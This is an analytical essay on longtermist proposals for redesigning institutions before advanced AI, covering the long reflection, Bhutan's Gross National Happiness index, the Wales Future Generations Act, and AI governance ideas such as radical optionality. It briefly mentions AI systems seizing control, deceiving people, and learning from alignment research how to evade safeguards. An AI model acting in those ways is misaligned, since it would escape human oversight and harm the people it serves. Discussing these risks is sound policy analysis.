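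Another reader asked when viatopians and piecemeal reformers would act differently, since both would pursue most of the goods on the list. MacAskill's best answer is the pace of AI. Tristan Katz, also a reader, objected that a positive vision of the transition could mislead people if the right course is to delay the transition until it is safe. But delay is compatible with viatopia, and the essay lists slowing down as an option.

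Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't address concentrated power or wealth. MacAskill discussed power in a later interview, and the summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* lists how widely power is distributed, and whether humans, AI systems or future generations hold it, among the open questions about viatopia. This gap matters for a redesign because a dictator could provide abundance, science, trade and safety from catastrophe, and structures meant to keep a good society stable would also protect a dictatorship from change.

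The computer scientist Wei Dai argued against the hope that better arguments will win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks the vast majority lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. He thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that nearly everyone accepted it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further, arguing that people are too flawed to build powerful AI yet, partly because they don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail.

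Dai's standard is demanding. Societies have abandoned slavery and extended the vote without first agreeing on a method of moral reasoning. But they made those changes over generations and could recover from their mistakes. A society facing lock-in might not have the time or the chance to recover.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a kind of viatopia called the long reflection, a stable and safe period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. In Ord's sequence of three phases, humanity first reaches existential security, in which the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its long-term potential is low and stays low. The long reflection comes second, and humanity takes irreversible steps, such as redesigning human biology, only after that.

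The proposal rests on the history of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that later generations will find equally appalling, and an irreversible choice would make those beliefs permanent. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) suggests that the period might last tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to settle other star systems. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be a tiny part of a history that might last billions of years.

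#### Whether people could reach it and keep it going

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach this state without first making some of the choices it is supposed to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous and perhaps irreversible decision. MacAskill has also suggested that the people who reflect might have enhanced minds, although whether to enhance human minds is one of the questions they would be reflecting on. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* describes the resulting objection to Ord's sequence, which is that safety and reflection can't be separate stages if every way of reducing risk also closes off some options.

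Ord prefers to avoid a single world state and would have only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. The economist Robin Hanson thinks such rules would be far too weak. Hanson (2021), *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, points out that irreversible change is common. Many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks that control would deserve to be called world government.

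The pause would also have to last its full length. Stocker argues that whoever broke it first might gain an enormous advantage, for instance by settling other star systems before anyone else. Each group would know that the others had this motive, which would make waiting less worthwhile. If the chance of a breach were only 1 in 1,000 each year, a 100-year pause would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting, while a 10,000-year pause would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

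MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not need to last long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. A shorter reflection would remove much of the temptation to defect. Stocker argued that even if a machine could finish the work in days, people would still have to avoid making an irreversible mistake while building it. They would also have to trust its conclusions, so the doubts about deceptive AI candidates for office apply here too.

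#### Whether they should want it

Hanson fears that a long pause for reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate could come to think it ideal, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it indefinitely. A reflection with no rule for ending it would be a form of lock-in. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson dislikes the idea because he has little interest in a future that is good by present human values. That may explain his attitude, but his argument about vetoes doesn't depend on his values.

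A pause might also make people worse at moral reasoning. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers a version in which economic growth stops, though it acknowledges that the proposal doesn't clearly require this. Historically, people who misunderstood the world suffered for it in war and commerce. Without such pressure, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe or because they stigmatised doubters. Without growth, people could gain only if others lost, and they would use moral arguments as weapons in disputes over resources. The essay recommends reflecting while growth and space settlement go ahead. People would then still face consequences for misunderstanding the world, but they would make some irreversible choices before the reflection was complete.

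There may also be no single answer. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can be incompatible. For example, no society could fully have both the broad political participation of Athens and the military discipline of Sparta. More time or intelligence wouldn't remove such a conflict. A reflection could still rule out terrible futures, which would be worth doing even if people then had to choose between several good ones.

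### AI as a constitutional moment

One writer rejects the idea of a single long debate and compares the arrival of AI to a constitutional moment, a period when a society has to renegotiate its basic structures much faster than in ordinary politics. These structures include laws, institutions, unwritten norms and shared ideas of what it means to live well. AI could cause such a moment because it would affect many areas of life quickly, introduce a new class of agents and make rulers less dependent on the people they govern.

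The old rules would have very different effects once the conditions around them had changed, so leaving them alone would not keep society as it was. But a hurried negotiation is a bad time to settle ultimate questions. The constitutional moment should therefore aim only to leave people able to deliberate slowly, with catastrophe avoided, power widely distributed and as little as possible locked in. This aim has much in common with the choice transition, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's name for the shift to a world whose main forces are deliberately chosen.

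In the slower period that follows, people would set limits that rule out atrocity and severe deprivation while remaining free to argue and experiment within them. Utopia would be that continuing argument. On this account, people largely create the norms they live by, so they could not simply ask an AI system for the correct values and adopt them. Even if the system's answer was right, people would experience the values as imposed from outside.

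The same writer finds viatopia useful as a general direction but doubts that futures can be ranked neatly enough for any of them to count as "near-best". MacAskill needs a cardinal ranking, one that measures how much better one future is than another as well as which is better. Without it, nobody can say whether a society has reached half the value of the best feasible outcome. MacAskill offers a substitute for people who reject cardinal value, a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This avoids cardinal values but still requires people to know what a near-best outcome would be.

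Despite this disagreement, a society could protect elections, disperse control of armed machines and put expiry dates on emergency powers without ranking distant futures. The harder problem is that the people negotiating new constitutional rules would already hold unequal power, and the most powerful would have reasons to prefer rules that are hard to renegotiate.

### Gross National Happiness in Bhutan

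Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said in the late 1970s that Gross National Happiness (GNH) was more important than gross domestic product. He ruled a small monarchy and could set this goal largely on his own authority. The government did not measure GNH until 2007–08, when the state-run Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies ran its first survey, of 950 people. The 2008 constitution directed the state to promote the conditions for pursuing GNH.

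The index has nine equally weighted domains, which the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* divides into 33 indicators.

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction, spirituality, positive emotions, negative emotions |
| Health | Self-reported health, disability, healthy days, mental health |
| Time use | Work, sleep |
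| Education | Schooling, literacy, knowledge, values |
| Cultural diversity and resilience | Native language, artistic skills, cultural participation, Driglam Namzha (the national code of dress and etiquette) |
| Good governance | Political participation, government performance, fundamental rights, services |
| Community vitality | Donations of time and money, family relationships, community relationships, safety |
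| Ecological diversity and resilience | Responsibility towards the environment, ecological issues, wildlife damage, urbanisation issues |
| Living standards | Household income per person, assets, housing |

The designers set a sufficiency level for each indicator. A person who reaches it in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators counts as happy, and everyone else counts as "not yet happy". *Gross National Happiness*, from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), explains that objective indicators weigh more than self-reported ones within each domain. Sabina Alkire, who helped to devise the statistical method, works at OPHI.

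#### The index worked through

The index equals 1 minus the share of people who are not yet happy multiplied by the average share of weighted indicators in which they fall short:

GNH = 1 − (share not yet happy × their average shortfall)

In the 2022 survey, 45.53 per cent of people were "narrowly happy" and had sufficiency in 59.67 per cent of the weighted indicators on average. Another 6.39 per cent were "unhappy", with average sufficiency of 45.24 per cent. Together they made up 51.92 per cent of the population, and their combined average sufficiency was 57.89 per cent. Their average shortfall was therefore 42.11 per cent, which gives

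GNH = 1 − (0.5192 × 0.4211) = 0.781

Each happy person adds 1 to the total before averaging, and everyone else adds their sufficiency score. Moving from 65 to 66 per cent therefore raises a person's contribution from 0.65 to 1, while moving from 50 to 65 per cent adds only 0.15. A government that wanted a better score could concentrate on people just below the line and neglect the worst off.

Most of the improvement since 2010, when the index stood at 0.743, came from people crossing the threshold. If those below it had been as far short in 2022 as in 2010, the index would still have reached about 0.775. The share of unhappy people also fell, from 10.4 to 6.4 per cent, so some of the worst-off benefited too.

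The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) reports in more detail on the interviews with 11,052 people. Housing, income, schooling, services and literacy improved. Mental health, healthy days, observance of Driglam Namzha, and cultural and political participation declined, which the Centre attributes partly to the pandemic. In the poorest fifth of the population, 29.2 per cent counted as happy, while 41 per cent of the richest fifth did not.

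#### What it changed

Officials have built GNH into their procedures. In 2008 the Centre developed a tool for screening proposed policies against selected indicators, and OPHI reports that planners used the indicators in the country's five-year plans. As of 2023, the government was only beginning to use the index to divide money among districts. OPHI's account shows that officials consult the index, but it doesn't compare their decisions with those they would have made without it. A government pursuing ordinary economic development would also hope for better housing and literacy. James Foster, an economist who helped devise the method, said at the 2023 launch that people would learn more about its effects on policy if other countries adopted it.

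Emigration suggests that many Bhutanese want something they have not gotten under the official goal. Since the pandemic, thousands of mostly young people have moved to Australia to study and work, including teachers, nurses and civil servants who are hard to replace. Household income is one of three indicators in a domain that carries a ninth of the index's weight, so a person could lack sufficient income, assets and housing and still count as deeply happy. People deciding whether to leave may give wages much more weight. Emigrants also drop out of the survey, so the index rises when someone who is not yet happy leaves.

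Emigration shows that a government can improve its score on its chosen goal while many citizens look for a different life abroad. It doesn't prove that GNH failed, because wages in Australia are many times higher and people also leave poor countries that have no such goal.

The cultural indicators have a harsher history. In 1989 the king's government made national dress and etiquette compulsory in many public settings as part of a national unity policy. During the 1990s roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people from southern Bhutan lived in refugee camps in Nepal. The authorities had expelled many of them or pressed them to leave. The king had defined the national culture and commanded the army and police. An official goal that includes a way of life can give a government grounds for coercing people who live differently.

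Revising the measure has been easier. The Centre has cut the questionnaire from 474 questions in the pilot to 152. It also runs the survey, so the state largely assesses its own performance on the goal it sets.

### The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act

Wales changed its goals through ordinary legislation. The Welsh assembly passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015, and its main duties took effect the following year. The Act sets seven goals for public bodies:

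- a prosperous Wales, with an innovative, low-carbon economy;
- a resilient Wales, with healthy ecosystems;
- a healthier Wales;
- a more equal Wales;
- a Wales of cohesive communities;
- a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language;
- a globally responsible Wales.

Ministers, councils, health boards and other listed bodies must set objectives that contribute to these goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also follow the sustainable development principle, which means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. This involves thinking about the long term, preventing problems, considering all the goals together, working with other bodies and involving the people affected. Each area has a public services board, which assesses local well-being and draws up a plan, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for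 Wales (2025).

The commissioner speaks for people who can't yet vote. The office can advise public bodies, review their work and publish recommendations, but it cannot veto a decision or withhold money. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have good reason not to. The Auditor General, who heads Audit Wales, separately examines whether public bodies apply the sustainable development principle.

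The goals are easy to revise. In April 2024, another Welsh law changed "decent work" to "fair work" in the definition of a prosperous Wales. A future majority could weaken or repeal the Act just as easily, so it does not protect future generations against a change of government.

#### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the Act was a Welsh Government plan to build about 14 miles of motorway south of Newport, at an estimated cost of £1.4 billion, to relieve congestion on the M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the plan as incompatible with the interests of future generations, but the inspector who led the public inquiry recommended building the road.

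In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme, citing its cost and other spending priorities. He said he would have refused it on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The Act gave opponents an official standard to appeal to and the commissioner a public platform. It didn't dictate the result, since the inspector and the First Minister reached opposite conclusions while it was in force, and another First Minister might have approved the road lawfully. The *Future Generations Report 2025*, by the commissioner's successor, credits the Act with helping to bring about "ambitious transport policies", but a minister worried about the budget could have cancelled this road without it.

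#### What the auditors found

The Auditor General reported in 2018 that many public bodies spoke enthusiastically about the Act but needed to apply it more systematically, according to Wired-Gov, which republishes official announcements. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) drew on five years of audits covering housing, health and social care, and climate and nature. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found good examples and changes in practice, but concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Audit Wales also found cases where public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration.

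These findings describe how public bodies work, and auditors can't observe what those bodies would have decided without the Act. The findings still count against the idea that new legal goals are enough to redirect a government, because ten years is long enough for a fair test and the auditors had access to the organisations. From outside government, *Still fighting for the future of Wales*, by the Centre for Local Economic Strategies (CLES), similarly reports that the system changes many supporters hoped for have yet to appear.

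Crompton urges public bodies to treat the sustainable development principle as a matter of value for money, because poor long-term choices leave later taxpayers with avoidable costs. But prevention often requires spending now for savings that appear years later, perhaps in another organisation's budget. A hospital with a waiting list has to treat its current patients first, and the Act gives it no extra money for prevention.

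## The argument that foresight and coordination must come first

Bhutan and Wales found it easier to change their official goals than to change how people and public bodies behaved. *On the emergence of history's reins* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes a similar gap for humanity as a whole. People are good at planning a building or a mass vaccination campaign, but they seldom try to plan what international politics should look like in fifty years, and they often fail when they do.

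Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see three obstacles. People have only a limited understanding of how their actions affect the distant future. Many of them care mostly about the near future. And conflict, politics and market failures make it hard for them to work together towards common goals. The two writers mainly want to describe this situation and recommend very little, but their description is a natural starting point for an argument that any redesign of institutions should wait:

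1. Competition and other forces that nobody chose still do much to decide how societies develop.
2. People can direct these forces only if someone with enough power has foresight, cares about the long term and can coordinate.
3. The world falls far short on all three.
4. If people attempt a redesign anyway, it will probably have effects they did not want, or competition will undo it.
5. Foresight and coordination can improve in time for the decisions that matter most.
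6. Societies should therefore improve foresight and coordination first, and redesign their institutions afterwards.

### Forces that nobody chose

Factory farming shows how such a force works. Many people like to eat meat, and markets respond to them. The resulting system of farming could spread without anyone wanting it, and many people find it morally repugnant. Laws, political institutions and corporations can have a similar effect even though people once chose them, because they keep operating in circumstances their founders did not foresee.

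Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses a much older example, the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers then had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world to prevent it.

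He calls this kind of future an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. It need not be bad. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied does not count, because the parties would have accepted it.

Modern life offers plenty of evidence against the idea that competition decides everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and cheaper energy would make these countries more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi accepts this evidence but suspects that this freedom from competition is temporary. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, but they might lose that margin if growth reached a physical limit while the population kept rising. Technology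 also now changes too fast for the practices best suited to one period to displace all the others before the next begins, but they would have time to do so if technology ever stopped changing.

Those possibilities lie far in the future, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe a way for competition to intensify much sooner. A company can now pursue its owners' values even when this lowers its profits, partly because its competitors cannot easily expand to take its place and partly because their owners and employees have consciences too. AI-run competitors might face neither limit. This danger is more important than the distant ones for anyone designing institutions for the next few decades.

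#### What deliberate efforts have achieved

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also list several large attempts to shape the world, including the framing of the United States Constitution, the abolition of slavery, communism and the founding of the United Nations. They think neither the number of supporters nor their competence explains very well which attempts succeeded. All the attempts had important consequences over the following decades that nobody expected.

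This impression comes from a short list, and it only partly supports the fourth premise, because a reform can have unexpected consequences and still succeed. Campaigners against slavery couldn't predict what the economies and politics of former slave societies would look like a century later, but they were still right to act. They knew what they wanted to end and could tell whether they had ended it. A redesign that removes a known evil may therefore need much less foresight than one that must produce a particular kind of society.

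### Who would do the steering

The choice transition would take place once a person or group with enough power met the three conditions in the second premise: seeing new social forces coming, caring about the long-term results and coordinating well enough to act. They would not have to control everything. A society might still be vulnerable to earthquakes, for example, as long as it could decide which new social forces gained influence.

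Many groups with competing aims could together meet the conditions without a single ruler, if they could recognise a harmful development early and agree to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate seems compatible with the idea. A single dominant state, an immortal dictator and an AI system that has taken control are also compatible with it.

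They observe that if AI destroyed many middle-class jobs, power might become more concentrated, which would make coordination easier. A dictator does not have to bargain with anyone. If the aim were only to maximize foresight and coordination, concentrating power would be one of the quickest ways to do it. Supporters of the argument therefore have to say who should get better at coordinating, and they have to include people who can restrain the most powerful.

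Putting foresight and coordination first matters more here than it would for an ordinary reform, because the choice transition would probably be permanent. A group that could see rivals coming and stop them would have little reason to give up control. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect that an effective transition would eventually lead to a lock-in of values, though possibly after a long reflection. They would like a broad coalition to get there before any single actor can seize control. They think this is probably not feasible today but may become so before the critical moment.

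The argument's conclusion also leaves out concern for the long term. A government with better forecasts would know what its debts or weapons will do in fifty years, but the forecasts would not make it care about those effects. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that concern might grow anyway, because people who care about the distant future are especially likely to invest in shaping the preferences of later generations. That would favour any movement concerned with the distant future, whether its aims were generous or fanatical.

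### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi asks what could stop competition from deciding the future and finds three possibilities.

The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that people do not want but that bring a military or economic advantage. States might form one by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls well short of a world government, since it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons but cannot force the country to stop. One state might also conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to something like 95. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might govern badly or fall apart.

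Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a world government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who prevented overfishing by themselves in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots, and the fishers watched one another to enforce the rules. States have managed something comparable at least once, when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

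Rival states face two obstacles that are harder to overcome. They may hide information about their strength, and they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory in that proportion instead of fighting. But with 60 per cent of the territory, the first country would be stronger and could demand more. The second country can foresee this and might prefer to fight while it still has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Technology could make promises easier to check and enforce, but it could also make deception easier, and Assadi does not claim to know which effect will be larger.

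The third possibility is a strong defensive advantage, which would let communities safely ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean were in this position before ships could reach them. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe may provide the same protection by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another. Nobody knows whether technology on Earth will eventually favour defence. If it did, communities could choose their own way of life without having to agree with anyone, so coordination is not the only way to escape competitive pressure.

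#### A lower bound on the probability

With a probability for each possibility, it is easy to work out how likely it is that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 equally likely futures have no world government. If 60 per cent of those also lack strong coordination, 360 remain, and if 60 per cent of these lack a strong defensive advantage, 216 remain. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 21.6 per cent.

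| Invented chance that each safeguard is missing, given that the earlier ones are | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 |

The result is a lower bound because a safeguard might exist and still fail. A world government, for instance, might not use its power to restrain competition. But the bound holds only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three safeguards are missing. If that were only 70 per cent likely, the 22 per cent would fall to 15. The countries that restrict nuclear power give some reason to doubt the certainty, since undirected competition has so far left them room to choose. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 10 per cent chance of that would lower the 22 per cent to 19.

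Assadi concludes that being very confident humanity will choose its future requires being very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. The last row of the table shows that three more modest judgements can provide this confidence, since an 80 per cent chance of each safeguard brings the bound below 1 per cent. However, each judgement must assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. Countries too hostile to form a common government would probably struggle to agree on treaties too. Increasing only the second figure from 0.6 to 0.8 for this reason raises the bound from 22 to 29 per cent.

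The model therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that forces no one chose could decide the future. It gives less support to any particular remedy, because trying to stop competition could create its own dangers, such as a tyrannical world government.

### Whether anyone could foresee enough

Assadi's model is about coordination and leaves out the problem of knowing what to agree on, which remains even if people can enforce any agreement. He says it is "very much open to doubt" whether the necessary knowledge is possible, and refers readers to the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) for the beginnings of a sceptical case.

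Some failures of foresight come from poor forecasting methods. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recall that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. A forecaster who took the existing trend seriously would have done better. Other failures are harder to avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that many of the most important developments of the last century, including new ideas and technologies, were not close to foreseeable in 1925, even for someone trying hard to predict them.

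If long-run effects are unknowable, waiting for enough foresight means waiting forever. That would weaken the case for delay, but it would also weaken the case for any grand design. The sensible response would be to make reversible changes and watch the results closely.

Caleb Watney, who is building a policy team at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, takes roughly this view. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* takes its title from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on how humanity could survive nuclear weapons and climate engineering. Von Neumann rejected the obvious master plans, such as banning the dangerous technologies, and expected most early guesses about the necessary political forms to be wrong. Watney adds a recent example. Two or three years before he wrote, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in training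 data so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that developers should leave it out, because models might learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier practice would have made the problem worse.

This resembles Popper's piecemeal reform, but Watney doubts that governments will have a decade for trial and error. They may have to fit the same cycles of learning into a few years, which they could do only if they measured results quickly. Some kinds of foresight would help with this even if no one can predict the distant future, such as an agency's ability to tell within weeks that a policy is failing.

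### Making the useful tools arrive first

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can improve foresight and coordination in time by speeding up particular uses of AI. For foresight, they suggest forecasting systems, reliable fact-checking and help with hard philosophical questions. For coordination, they suggest automated negotiation, checks on treaty compliance, and monitoring that reveals dangerous activity without exposing everything else. They also suggest tools against specific dangers, such as automated alignment research and screening for new pandemic viruses.

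They don't expect anyone to bring such a tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. The gain might be only weeks or months for the most profitable or fashionable tools, but it could be many months or even years for those with no obvious buyer. They think even a small gain could matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because it could change the order in which things happen. Suppose, with invented dates, that in month 24 AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus, and that a screening system won't be ready until month 26, leaving the world exposed for two months. If extra work brings the system forward by three months, it will be ready a month before the danger.

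Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to gain this time. Developers can collect the specialised data a tool will need, design tests of how well it works, or build software around existing models to make them better at the task. Companies and governments can reserve computing power for research on the most useful tools. Other obstacles have little to do with AI. For example, officials in a ministry may not use a forecasting system because its interface is poor or because they do not trust the supplier.

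One attraction of this plan is that it can start without the coordination it is meant to improve. If the world is bad at coordinating, a plan that begins with a worldwide agreement to slow down is unlikely to get started. A single company, charity or government can usually start building a useful tool without anyone's permission. For this reason, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would like about 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk to be building such tools already, with the share perhaps rising above half later.

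But the same tools also create three dangers, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge. A small clique could use better coordination to gain and hold power in ways that harm everyone else. The ability to make binding commitments could start a race to make threats, since someone who can prove they will carry out a threat can extort concessions from others. Humanity could also bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them. The first danger is a particular problem for their plan, because anyone can carry it out without permission, so nobody controls who gets the tools first. Large companies and security agencies have the money and data to use them earliest.

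Some of these tools therefore support the argument more than others. A public forecasting system can inform a parliament, its opponents and foreign governments at the same time, while a private system that coordinates the members of one faction mainly strengthens that faction.

### Decisions that cannot be left until later

A stronger version of the case for delay holds that alignment is the only problem people need to solve now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could work out how to govern society better than anyone alive today. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

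Proponents of this argument object that some problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence might come soon afterwards, but the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI could also damage public reasoning before anyone could use AI to repair it.

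Other opportunities may close early even if the problem itself arrives late:

- Early rules set precedents. States are now settling norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little effective change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027.
- Some things take years however clever the advisers are. People need time to negotiate treaties and to learn a subject well enough to judge advice on it. Politicians and chief executives also hold office for years, so whoever is in post when superintelligence arrives may be hard to replace.
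- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a veil of ignorance, after Rawls's idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know what place they will have in society.

A made-up example shows why the last of these opportunities is valuable. Suppose that two states have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence, that the winner gets all the power, and that each state values a share of power at the square root of that share, so each further gain matters less. Without a deal, each state expects a value of 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. If both promise that the winner will leave 20 per cent to the loser, each expects 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.67, so both are better off. But once the race is over, the winner gets a value of 1 by breaking the promise and 0.89 by keeping it.

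The rivals can therefore make the deal before the race ends, but it is worthless unless something binds the winner afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to postpone agreements until coordination improves, because by the time negotiators have tools that could enforce the deal, one side may already know that it is likely to win and refuse to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same pattern within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take full control of the government, but such a rule would be harder to pass once particular people could see that it would apply to them.

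Postponing the decision can also change who makes it. Assadi imagines digital minds that people can copy and modify to make them better at their jobs. After long competition, the surviving minds might want quite different things from the minds people first created. If someone then ended the competition and deliberately chose a future, the values behind that choice would already be a product of competition.

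People do not need to settle everything now, and some early agreements are useful because they postpone a decision. For example, states could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or to send them only with widespread approval. That would leave time to work out, with better help, how to divide the resources of space.

#### Getting better help sooner

Early work can also affect how useful later AI is. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in March 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments could remove such obstacles and train their staff in advance. Developers could decide whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge them, and whether it should help with a plan that serves only the politician's own interests. People also have to decide who gets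 this advice, because if only a few leaders have it, others will find it hard to hold them to account.

These are decisions about institutions, and people have to make them before the improved foresight exists. The fifth premise is therefore true for some decisions and false for others. A society can reasonably wait to decide who owns distant planets, but it cannot put off deciding who will command the first automated army.

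### Waiting until AGI has arrived

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, disagrees about what people can usefully do in advance. He thinks detailed policy on superintelligence will become workable only after companies have widely deployed AGI. Until then, too few voters and politicians will take the subject seriously enough to support measures on the right scale. Experts also know too little about the technology that will follow AGI, its risks and the governments that will have to deal with them. He says most of the specific proposals made so far for superintelligence turned out not to apply.

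It would be hard to think clearly in the period after AGI. Office workers who had lost their jobs might support any measure that promised relief. Countries without access to the best AI might strike at a rival before it became stronger. Legislators would receive urgent warnings about everything at once and could miss the important ones. Leicht compares the decisions of this period to pouring the concrete for a dam. At Italy's Vajont dam in the 1960s, engineers came under pressure to ignore early warning signs, and the disaster that followed killed thousands of people.

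He would therefore protect the conditions for good policymaking now and leave detailed policies until later. That means preparing for the effects of AI on jobs, giving more countries access to advanced systems and making sure governments understand the technology. He agrees that capacity should come first, but his idea of capacity is broader. A government could have excellent forecasts and still choose badly during mass unemployment or a war scare.

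All of this depends on a substantial gap between the deployment of AGI and superintelligence. Leicht thinks the gap will probably last years, because firms will be slow to adopt AGI and researchers will need further breakthroughs and more computing power. He says his argument isn't meant for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies now see a realistic chance that AI will begin a self-reinforcing cycle of improvement within 12 to 24 months. They may be wrong, and shortages of hardware or experimental data could slow the cycle. But anyone who gives their forecast some weight has a reason to draft a few measures on superintelligence before AGI is in wide use.

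### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose "radical optionality", a policy meant to make sense whether the gap turns out to be long or short. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well in case regulation becomes necessary.

The argument rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI could realistically arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits. Any technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start.

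The fourth assumption is the basis of their case against leaving AI to the market until a crisis occurs. A government that has to recruit experts, set up secure testing and obtain legal powers all at once is likely to act late and clumsily. The second assumption is the basis of their case against detailed rules now. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer almost immediately made mostly obsolete. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying base model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to correct the threshold.

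#### What governments would build

Most of the measures would give governments better information. Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. Auditors would later check whether companies kept to those policies. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if their employer had broken no law. Public agencies would test advanced models and help developers protect those models from theft. Governments would hire more technical experts than they currently need, so that enough were available in an emergency.

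The legal powers would be flexible. Some rules would take effect only if a specified event occurred, such as a model showing a dangerous capability. An agency, which can act faster than a legislature, would update technical definitions. Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws while there are no federal rules to replace them, because the ban would remove options without creating any.

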